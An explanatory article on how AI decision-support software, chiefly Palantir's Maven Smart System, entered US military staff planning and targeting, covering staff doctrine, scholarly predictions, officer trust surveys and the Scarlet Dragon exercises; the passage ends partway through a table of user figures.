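# AI decision support in military planning, and why its adoption surprised staff officers

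## What does a military staff do, and where does AI fit in?

AI decision support in military planning is the use of artificial intelligence to help commanders and their staffs understand a situation, compare plans, choose targets and write orders, while a person makes the decision. The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. One Army corps first experimented with it in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that every combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. A combatant command is a US headquarters that directs all forces in one region or for one function. The software does parts of a job that staff officers used to do with maps and paper, and later with spreadsheets and slides, so its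 effects are hard to understand without knowing that job.

### The commander and the staff

A headquarters consists of a commander and the staff and systems that support command. The commander decides which plan to follow, where to accept risk and when to send in the reserve. Staff officers gather and analyse the information for those decisions, recommend a choice and write the resulting orders. Under the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), commanders can delegate tasks and the authority to do them but remain responsible for everything the staff does or fails to do. Staff officers owe the commander honest advice, including unwelcome advice, but once the commander has decided, they carry out the decision even if they argued against it. Vego (2018), a professor at the US Naval War College, points out in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking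 Process* that combat decisions traditionally came from the "commander's estimate of the situation", a name that puts the commander, not the staff, at the centre.

A military staff is divided by subject into numbered sections. Section 2 handles intelligence, which covers the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians in the area. Section 3 handles operations, section 4 logistics and section 5 plans. Most brigades have no plans section, so their operations section also leads planning. A letter before the number shows the level. A brigade has an S-2, while a division or corps, which a general commands, has a G-2. Other sections handle personnel, communications and relations with civil authorities. An executive officer, or a chief of staff at higher levels, coordinates all the sections.

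Each section keeps what the Army calls a running estimate, a continuous assessment of the situation from its own point of view. The logistics section tracks how much fuel and ammunition the units have and how fast they use it, and judges whether what remains is enough for the next operation. Staffs tend to leave out that last judgment. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL, 2025), commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need, mostly because the estimates are incomplete and staffs present raw data with no analysis. Software that only delivered more data faster would not fix this problem and might well make it worse.

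### One brigade mission in seven steps

The military decision-making process is the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. In 2022 the Army moved it into a separate planning manual, a change it announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. The steps had already appeared on the cover of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* in 1997.

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, to seize a bridge within two days so the rest of the division can cross the river. The process starts with *receipt of the mission*. The executive officer assembles the staff and works out how much time they have, and the commander gives initial guidance. The staff then sends the brigade's battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming so they can begin to prepare.

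In *mission analysis* the staff reads the division's order closely to establish what the brigade must do, with which forces and by when. The intelligence section studies the river, the roads and the defenders, and describes at least the most likely and the most dangerous things the enemy might do. This step produces a mission statement, the commander's intent, guidance for the planners and, finally, another warning order.

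In *course of action development*, the staff invents possible plans, called courses of action, for carrying out the mission. The brigade might have two: a direct assault on the bridge, or a crossing by boat upstream followed by an attack from the side. Planners begin with rough historical ratios, usually three attackers to one defender when the defender is in prepared positions. They normally count units two levels below their own, so a brigade counts companies. If the intelligence section believes that two enemy companies have dug in at the bridge, the brigade would need about six by this ratio. The U.S. Army calls such comparisons "provisional at best", because morale, leadership and the state of the equipment can make them wrong. The staff produces a written statement and a map sketch for each course of action. The commander may choose one, merge them, or reject them all and have the staff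 start again.

The next step is *course of action analysis*, better known as war-gaming. The staff plays each plan through as a series of actions, reactions and counteractions. One technique, the box method, isolates a single critical area, such as a river crossing. The brigade's engineers move up to the bank, enemy artillery fires on them, the brigade's guns reply, and someone records what went wrong. The staff uses the results to produce a synchronization matrix, which shows which unit does what and when. It also produces a decision support template, which marks when and where the commander will have to make a choice, without settling that choice in advance. For example, the commander may have to decide whether to switch to the upstream crossing if the defenders blow up the bridge.

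In *course of action comparison*, the staff scores the remaining plans against criteria such as speed or expected losses, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results in a decision matrix. The totals look more exact than they are, and in 2016 the Army had to correct the manual's instructions on weighting. *Course of action approval* is up to the commander, who hears the staff's recommendation and may overrule it. The staff then sends the battalions a final warning order that identifies the chosen plan. In *orders production*, the staff writes the operations order, which sets out what subordinate units must do, when and why. Its main text is fairly short, but it has many annexes, each assigned to a particular section. The intelligence section, for instance, writes Annex B.

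Kuczynski (2023), an analyst at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, writes in *Military Decision-Making Process* that commanders and staffs consistently do better at the Army's training centres when they have practised the method beforehand. Kuczynski describes the accompanying handbook as an attempt to reverse negative trends in those exercises.

### Larger headquarters and the targeting cycle

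Headquarters that command several services at once use the joint planning process. Its steps, listed in the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)*, are nearly the same: planning initiation, mission analysis, four steps on courses of action, and plan or order development. The joint process differs in its scale and in who is waiting for the result. NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher, explained that the same process serves long-term campaigns that direct daily activities, contingency plans for wars that may never happen, and sudden crises. The result may therefore be a plan kept for possible later use rather than an order. *Joint Operation Planning*, from the commercial handbook publisher The Lightning Press, describes frequent talks between military and civilian leaders to give the President and the defense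 secretary workable options.

Targeting means choosing what to strike, deciding what to strike it with, approving the strike and assessing the result. If the brigade wants aircraft to hit the artillery behind the river, its request enters the deliberate targeting cycle, which runs for three days before the first aircraft takes off. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the cycle back from the day of the strikes. Between 72 and 60 hours before, senior commanders set objectives. Between 60 and 36 hours before, staffs develop targets and rank them in a list. Between 48 and 18 hours before, planners match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and refuelling, and assemble a master attack plan. By 12 hours before, they have turned that plan into an air tasking order, which specifies every air mission for a 24-hour period. Crews then fly the missions, and analysts assess the damage and feed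 their findings into the next list. Dynamic targeting deals with unforeseen targets, but it relies on a small number of aircraft on alert and cannot handle dozens of changes. A brigade with two days to take a bridge has already missed the start of the deliberate cycle. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the study's two authors saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks.

### What makes software a decision support system

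Much of a military staff's work is collecting information from many places, putting it into a usable form, and passing it on. An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather data, present it and suggest options, while a person decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clear definition in the literature and propose six functions, all of which a system should perform.

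| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in one up-to-date store | Drone images, intelligence reports, supply figures, orders, social media posts |
| Generate | Draws conclusions from the store to suit one user's role | Shows a logistics planner which units will run short of ammunition first, with ways to resupply them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An officer on watch arranges a screen around one task |
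| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Sends a fire order to an artillery unit after a human approves it |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | Removes whatever a recipient has no clearance to see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older military systems | Reads the state of each artillery unit from the Army's fire-control software, so that nobody retypes it |

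A chatbot that only answers questions does not meet this definition, and neither does a program that only labels photographs, though either can be part of a system that does. In the two cases that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied, ammunition supply and the air tasking cycle, the main obstacle was getting at the data, not writing the software. Much of the data sits with individual units in slides and home-made spreadsheets. If a battalion in the bridge example keeps its ammunition count in such a file, the software cannot warn anyone that the guns will run out.

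### Image recognition, language models and autonomous weapons

People often call all military software of this sort "AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They argue that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another, so a debate about "military AI" can easily lack a specific subject. For headquarters, three technologies need to be distinguished.

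Image recognition finds objects in pictures. Developers train a model on many examples until it can mark a tank or an aircraft in new footage. A large language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text, answers questions and drafts documents. Both produce information for a person to read. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack a target without a further human decision. Older examples include the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which date from the 1980s and can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch on that mode.

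Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) draw the same line in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They count as decision support only cases in which a human uses an AI system to make a decision, and exclude physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds or coordinating a swarm of drones. The distinction depends on how the algorithm is used, since the same kind of image recognition can put a box around a tank on an officer's screen or guide a drone into it. The "automate" function comes closest to physical control because the software itself passes the order to the guns. It counts as decision support only because a human must approve the order first, and the value of that approval depends on how carefully the person checks.

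In the bridge example, the staff would use image recognition during mission analysis. Drones film the far bank for hours, a model marks what look like vehicles and gun positions, and the intelligence section decides which of them are real and what they reveal about the defence. Once the attack has begun, the staff could use it again to find new targets and assess the damage after a strike. Image recognition typically works less well in settings that differ from its training images. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Similarly, a model trained on images of tanks in the desert may do poorly in a wooded river valley.

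Language models would be used wherever the staff reads and writes. In mission analysis, a model could read the division's order and annexes, list the brigade's tasks and draft the running estimates. In the experiment behind *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), two students at the Army's staff college did this step with AI agents, programs that each handled one part of the work, and the organisers compared them with an ordinary staff of fourteen. For course of action development, the Army Research Laboratory (2026) presents an experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In orders production, a model could draft the annexes. Pfaff (2026), writing for the Army War College in *Fighting with Data*, expects staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it, which is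 roughly what the Center for Army Lessons Learned already wants from them.

A language model's errors are harder to notice than a box around the wrong truck. CSET, summarizing the work by Probasco and colleagues, warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently and invent justifications for it. An annex with a wrong grid reference reads as smoothly as a correct one. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major who examined COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, worries more about the numbers fed into the model. Gallitelli's example is the count of enemy dead in Vietnam, which American units inflated to please their superiors and which then served as a measure of progress.

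War-gaming is the least certain use for either technology. Probasco and colleagues separate tools that describe a situation or help to plan from tools that predict, and they call for extra scrutiny of predictions about human behaviour because some of the uncertainty cannot be removed. After a thousand tosses of a coin, we can estimate its odds well but not know how the next toss will land. A language model can suggest a dozen ways the defenders might respond when the first company reaches the bridge, which could help a tired staff, but the brigade still will not know which one the enemy commander will choose.

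## What did officers and scholars expect AI to do in war?

For most of the past decade, writers on AI and war paid much more attention to weapons than to staffs. In *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) lists more than fifteen books and articles whose authors thought a revolution in lethal autonomy was coming soon. Most had in mind the drone swarm, a large group of small aircraft that coordinate among themselves and attack without human direction. They had some reason to expect this, because in October 2016 the Pentagon flew 103 small Perdix drones that made collective decisions and adjusted their own formation, and the next year a Chinese company flew a swarm of 119.

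### Robots first

Some senior officials expected much the same. Bob Work, deputy defense secretary under President Obama, said "shame on us" if the first one through a breach in ten years' time was not a robot. As late as 2024, Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, imagined soldiers drinking coffee in their offices while an AI system ran the robots at the front. Lushenko (2026) quotes the passage in *AI, trust, and the war room* as an example of leaders assuming that soldiers will trust AI.

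The case for using machines in combat was that they react faster than people and that sending them forward puts fewer soldiers at risk. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, calls the underlying idea substitution, meaning that a robot takes over a soldier's job and everything around the job stays the same. Lindsay thinks Cold War films such as *The Terminator* did much to establish this picture. Lindsay objects that replacing the horse with the car also required roads, repair shops and petrol stations. King objects that nobody has evidence about the future, so anyone who extrapolates from a demonstration is speculating.

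Official strategy papers emphasised intelligence and staff work instead. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt and Work themselves led, wrote that perhaps no national security function suited AI better than intelligence work. In 2021 the British defence ministry's data strategy quoted Boris Johnson, then prime minister, on how AI could help a soldier in hostile territory. The AI in his example does a staff officer's job. After satellites or drones detect a distant ambush, it works out the best response and offers a choice of an air strike, a drone swarm or a cyberattack.

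### Cheap prediction and expensive judgement

A smaller group of scholars expected AI to matter most inside organisations, and to make people more important there. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) start from economics and split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They define prediction as using available information to fill in what is missing, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a blurred shape in a photograph, and judgement as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When the price of bread falls, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, they argue, machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgement more valuable because prediction needs both.

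In the bridge example, a model might estimate how likely it is that the defenders have mined the bridge, but it cannot determine how many soldiers the commander should be willing to lose for it. And if the model produces forty such estimates where the intelligence section used to produce five, somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that how much a machine can take over depends on whether there are enough data and whether someone can make the judgement in advance. They sort military work by these two conditions.

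| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement can be settled in advance** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Judgement is difficult** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

Most of what a staff does therefore falls under joint work, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the software.

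AI moves power to the top if a commander can state a judgement once and have machines apply it to thousands of cases. But Goldfarb and Lindsay thought most cases in war need fresh judgement, which moves power down to the junior people who must read each prediction, ask whether the data behind it are any good, and weigh the politics. They pointed out that headquarters had already grown larger and better educated as surveillance data multiplied, and they expected demand for skilled people to keep rising, along with "endless debugging" of command systems.

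An enemy might exploit this dependence by poisoning the data or pushing the war into situations for which nobody had trained the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) concluded in *Prediction and Judgment* that wars fought with AI would probably bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and chronic controversy, while other writers promised quick victories.

Lindsay then asked which military tasks would suit AI. Commercial AI developed with shared technical standards, plentiful data and the rule of law, all of which are much scarcer in war. Lindsay reviewed eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had set for successful machine learning, including large data sets, clear goals and a task that does not change quickly. Only tolerance for error looked easier to meet in war, though not in a hostage rescue or with nuclear weapons.

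But armies are also bureaucracies, with doctrine, forms and standard procedures. Lindsay expected automation to work best where the work was most bureaucratic, as in logistics, administration, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. The seven-step planning method, with its matrices and fixed annexes, is very bureaucratic, so by this reasoning AI should be better at drafting Annex B than at choosing where to cross a river. However, Lindsay warned that staff work, like combat, needs constant judgement and that automation would fall short of the ideal.

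Lindsay expected AI to fall short of the claims made for it, so he advised armed forces to "prepare to be disappointed" and to give their people the freedom to repair and adapt it. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme, had made a related point. He observed that military software usually became reliable because programmers fixed it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter. But a missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting perhaps an hour.

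### King's interviews and the critics

King (2025), in *AI, Automation, and War*, takes the same side of the debate, drawing on interviews with 126 people in the armed forces, government, think tanks and technology companies of the United States, Britain and Israel. (Jacobin's review of the book, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, gives the number as 123.) King argues that AI helps armed forces plan, find targets and conduct cyber operations because it processes more data than people can, but that it will not replace commanders. King sees a larger change in who works in a headquarters, because armed forces need civilian programmers and data specialists to sit beside the military staff and make the software work. King calls this partnership a "military-tech complex".

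King's thesis is narrower than his title suggests, since he looks only about five years ahead, as Kaushik Roy notes in StrategyPage's *Book Review*. Others doubt that the commander's role is as safe as King thinks, even within that period. At the book's launch, reported by the University of Exeter, the panellist Simona Soare drew on experiments with armed forces to suggest that AI might soon filter so much of the data that it frames, or even determines, how a commander thinks. The objection also applies to Goldfarb and Lindsay, whose argument depends on a fairly clear distinction between prediction and judgement. A commander who sees only the three threats that the software ranked highest still chooses among them, but has left part of the judgement to the software.

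Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, argues this point using King's own material from Gaza, where officers had so little time for each target that they were mostly approving what the software had selected. King mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, only once in the book. He argues that commanders who defer to AI make "a collective human choice". Alnajar accepts this as sociology but denies that choosing to defer is the same as exercising oversight. Alnajar's distinction matters more to a staff than King's point, since an officer can sign every order without checking any of them.

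### Hermes and the smaller staff

Planners could try out language models for themselves. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) described an early trial of Hermes, an experimental model built by Scale AI, with officers at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Benjamin Jensen taught at the school, and Dan Tadross managed defence accounts at Scale AI.

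The students' exercise was about deterring an adversary across a whole region without going to war. A volunteer team from Scale AI loaded Hermes with military doctrine, including the adversary's, and with open-source intelligence and academic writing on deterrence. The team taught the students how to question it, then logged their questions and talked with them about their experiences. Many questions concerned economics and politics, such as trade links, election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects. Others were about doctrine, such as what a joint blockade is or how a certain country uses its diesel submarines. Jensen and Tadross found Hermes outstanding on doctrine and helpful for working out what the enemy might do. They also noted that language models tended to struggle with distances and counting, and planners have to measure roads and count companies.

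Jensen and Tadross hoped that later versions would draw on historical cases, read map symbols and work with classified plans. They also insisted that people remained responsible for checking the answers, because the model could invent things. The trial is weak evidence that Hermes improved planning, since they report no comparison with students who planned without it and no marks for the finished plans. They called the pilot only illustrative. The trial is more useful as a record of what informed enthusiasts wanted in the spring of 2023, which was a well-read assistant to argue with rather than one that would write the plan.

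Jensen and Tadross thought it might take a generation to adapt doctrine, organisations and training to AI. Two years later, in an April 2025 War on the Rocks article with Matthew Strohmeyer, they forecast that AI agents representing planners, logisticians and intelligence officers would emerge within a few years. Jensen and Strohmeyer made the case more fully that July in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

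Jensen and Strohmeyer criticised the inherited staff structure itself, which they traced back 200 years to Napoleon. They argued that AI can now combine intelligence, refine threat assessments and recommend actions, cutting decisions that took days to minutes. A large, centralised staff cannot keep up. It is also vulnerable, because China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three designs for a smaller staff that works with AI, called Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and judged the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. They still wanted human experts to verify the AI's recommendations and to take over if the networks failed. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen warned that without reform, especially of officer education,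 the military would stay in the "Napoleonic staff trap" of adding people whenever problems get harder.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer worked for Scale AI. Both organizations had reasons to welcome the study's conclusion, though that does not make its argument wrong. An article in Military Strategy Magazine was more cautious, describing the debate about future staffs as "significant speculation".

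Jensen and Strohmeyer expect staffs to need fewer officers, because software will collect and combine information. Goldfarb and Lindsay instead expect more demand for people, because someone has to judge each extra prediction and faster operations need more coordination. Who is right probably depends on how much of a staff's day is spent assembling information and how much is spent working out what it means, which may well differ between a logistics section and a plans section.

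### Slow procurement and wary officers

Even people who wanted AI in headquarters often expected the military itself to hinder its adoption. Jensen and Tadross named culture and bureaucracy as the most likely barriers. They pointed out that PowerPoint had taken a generation to replace acetate, the transparent sheets on which staffs used to draw their plans. Their article opens with a fictional Colonel Luddite, who ignores a major's analysis and wants his whiteboard sketch turned into a slide. The British defence ministry complained in its data strategy that contracts, technology and habits kept its data in silos. At King's book launch, Rob Bassett Cross also cited regulation and the difficulty of getting good data from a battlefield as barriers.

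Lindsay worried about procurement for a different reason. Contractors and their sponsors inside the bureaucracy gain directly from AI programmes, while the risks are spread widely and few outsiders can evaluate the claims. Those incentives could lead the Pentagon to buy too much AI and accept claims about it too readily.

The expectation that officers would distrust AI had a precedent in research on drones. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that the soldiers who coordinate air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops were under fire, although drone operators disputed the finding. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment on trust in AI with officers at that college and the Naval War College, which train the officers from whom the military picks its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers, most of them between 36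 and 55 years old, gave more than 800 ratings, but Lushenko says the sample does not represent the US military as a whole (*Trust but verify*, 2024).

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher randomly varies many features of a product to measure how much each one changes people's opinion of it. He asked the officers to imagine that US Army forces used a new "AI-enabled military technology" in a large war against an equal opponent. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions differed in nine attributes: platform, purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilians killed, friendly soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology.

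| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, Russia or an ally also had it. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

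On average, the officers were less sceptical than that comment or Lushenko's account suggests. Their trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale, and fell below it, to 0.47, when civilian deaths were highest. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when a human shared control. Both preferences favour the kind of software that staffs use. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets. The cadets trusted AI more than the officers did, and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a great deal to the mission.

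An experiment like this can show which features raise or lower trust, which helps designers and commanders decide what to reassure officers about. It is a poor guide to how much officers will use a particular system. The scenario described an unspecified technology in a war, not a program for drafting orders, and it gave the system's accuracy and the number of deaths in advance, which an officer looking at a recommendation on a screen would not know. Lushenko also points out that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that trust may change as people gain experience. Most importantly, officers may have little choice. Lushenko acknowledges that they may have to adopt AI because politicians and senior commanders tell them to, and a major who distrusts the software will still use it every morning if the commander expects the briefing to come from it.

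## How did Maven spread from one corps to the whole US military?

Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, started the programme that put AI into American headquarters. In April 2017 he signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, known as Project Maven, and put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Cukor had joined Work's strategy group after arriving at the Pentagon in 2016 and had persuaded Work to concentrate on AI, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study that draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors.

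### From drone video to a clickable map

Drones over Afghanistan and Iraq were filming more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Cukor's first idea was modest. He wanted software that would pick out objects in the footage, which commercial programs could already do with ordinary pictures. One presentation illustrated the idea with a James Bond chase through a market, with labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appearing on screen.

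Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested against the company's part in military AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a withdrawal, while Manson says that Google did not exactly drop out but chose not to renew. Cukor lost Google's help with image recognition, and he had also hoped the company would build a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. He called Palantir, whose data software he already believed in, and pitched the idea, which became Maven Smart System.

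Palantir was a divisive choice because it had sued the Army in 2016 to get contracts. It joined Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, the defence firm that brought in and managed the project's suppliers. It later won a direct contract as the main supplier of the screens and workflow software.

The map also changed the purpose of the project. Labelling drone video is intelligence work, but a map that lets users go from a dot to a strike also concerns the operations section and the artillery. The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven, but Cukor, who had written about joining intelligence to operations, found more interested partners in the XVIII Airborne Corps: Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, and General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, the corps commander. According to Probasco, the change caused friction between the intelligence and operations communities,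 some of it probably over money that the intelligence side had expected to spend on its own plans.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The Army keeps the XVIII Airborne Corps, which commands four divisions, ready to deploy anywhere at short notice. The corps first experimented with Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the experiment did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote O'Callaghan's more favorable description, that it showed "the art of the possible". The corps then built a series of exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, around the software. The series began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. MeriTalk (2024), reporting a speech by the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, dates the first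 exercise to December 2020.

The target in that exercise was a single inflatable tank, set in the open at the corps' base in North Carolina. Soldiers and Marines found it using commercial satellite images and an algorithm, then sent its position digitally to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. C4ISRNet reports Cogbill as saying that passing the target took 743 minutes, or more than twelve hours. By August 2024, after at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon, the corps could do it in under a minute. Both figures measure how long it took to pass a target between units, not how often the algorithm marked the wrong object. A tank in the open is also fairly easy to find.

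Each exercise takes a headquarters through the whole targeting process. Units begin with simple simulations and work up to live rounds against practice targets. In one exercise, participants scanned 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and finished by dropping two bombs on a range, according to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*.

The companies updated the software every 90 days, in step with the exercises. O'Callaghan set goals for each version, the companies built it, and soldiers tried it in an exercise. Their complaints shaped the next version. Software developers call this approach DevSecOps, because development, security and operations happen together. The contracts set goals rather than fixed requirements, so O'Callaghan could change his mind when something failed. Sometimes the programme gave several companies the same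 task and compared the results. At various times it had two screen designers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of image recognition. Cogbill said that the corps retested the algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and sent them back to the companies for more work.

Company engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the system and noted which features annoyed them. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it for different conditions. Parnas had observed that military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, and the Scarlet Dragon exercises let programmers do this regularly before a war.

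The exercises also overcame much of the soldiers' early doubt about the software. One soldier had initially said of AI for artillery, "This s--- don't work." Even with more experience, operators still switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, which Probasco considers justified scepticism. These users could tell when the software was failing and had someone to complain to, but an officer who receives a login years later may have neither advantage.

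Jensen and Tadross had expected bureaucracy to slow the adoption of AI, but the Maven team avoided much of it by using research agreements instead of ordinary procurement. One agreement, through the Army Research Laboratory, accounted for 70% of the funding. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Some started work before they had a contract, and a few worked at a loss because they believed in the mission or liked the technical problem. Many start-ups could not have afforded that, so other units may struggle to copy the method. In a 2022 report, the Pentagon's inspector general approved of how the team managed its contracts but wanted it to write down its procedures so that others could use them.

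### What Kurilla's sponsorship did

In 2020 Kurilla told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". He then judged O'Callaghan and Cukor by whether targeting became more efficient, not by whether they met software milestones. This let his team discard parts of the product, whereas teams that must meet milestones tend to finish what they first described, even if users dislike it.

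His backing also mattered because neither the Army nor the joint force had sanctioned the exercises at first. Cogbill called the early ones "a pickup game", and the corps relied on units that wanted to train and came with whatever they had. In early 2023 Scarlet Dragon was noticed by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which began to pay for exercises and helped the corps keep its software licences.

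By then Kurilla had left the corps. His successor, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, continued the series and argued at the 2023 live-fire exercise for better use of data across all the services (DefenseScoop, 2023). The U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* lists Central Command, units from every branch and NATO allies among the participants.

Maven spread from one corps, which had used it for artillery, to a regional headquarters after Kurilla moved to Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East. He already knew what he wanted from the system. Cogbill said that Kurilla introduced a "data-centric" way of commanding there that included elements of Maven. By 2024 the command's version drew on 179 sources of data, according to Manson's book.

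The corps brought Maven to Europe soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when it sent people to help European Command set up a targeting cell. Manson regards this as the US military's first serious use of the system. The algorithms performed poorly at first because nobody had trained them for snow or Russian tanks. The staff gathered more satellite pictures, called technology companies such as Microsoft, and had algorithms retrained overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The Americans passed what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a phrase meant to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

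Kurilla was one of several causes of Maven's spread. Work had provided money and political protection, Cukor's contracts made quick changes possible, and the war in Ukraine created an urgent need. But Kurilla commanded both the corps that developed Maven and, later, one of its biggest users, which suggests that a determined commander could do a lot to speed adoption.

### Did 20 people match 2,000?

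The best-known claim about Maven also comes from the corps. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

Probasco does not say what "performance" means. It could mean the time from finding a target to striking it, the number of targets an hour, the quality of the choices, or some mixture. The study gives no figures for either cell and no error rate. The claim does have data behind it, because the corps shared records from the system with CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. But the corps was a formal partner in the research, so the study was not an outside audit.

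Sources disagree about the date of the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022, while CSIS ties it to the 2023–2024 exercises, perhaps because Probasco's team did its interviews between June 2023 and February 2024. The wording has also grown stronger. The result was first described as an ability to match a performance, but the later CSET study described 20 people who "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel".

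The comparison is between an exercise and a war. In 2003 the enemy moved, hid and fired back, the targeting went on for weeks, and striking the wrong target could kill civilians. In an exercise the organisers choose the practice targets and decide when the event ends, so a small team does not have to keep working through sickness, exhaustion and night shifts. It is also unclear whether the 20 included the company engineers who worked alongside the soldiers.

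Even if the figures are right, AI may not account for all of the improvement. Satellites and military networks also improved a great deal over those two decades. Cukor has estimated that before such systems, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By that rough estimate, software could save most of the labour by combining the data, even without image recognition.

The result is good evidence that a well-practised unit can run the targeting process with far fewer people than before, but it does little to support cutting a wartime staff by 99%. Army leaders also wanted to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Divided evenly among 20 people, that would leave each person 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

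### From thousands of users to more than 100,000

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for Maven, worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the contract would bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing growing demand. Both figures are limits on spending, so they don't show how much the government actually paid.

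The newest user figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Date | Users | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 20,000 | Statement by the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of Maven |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, looking back in September |
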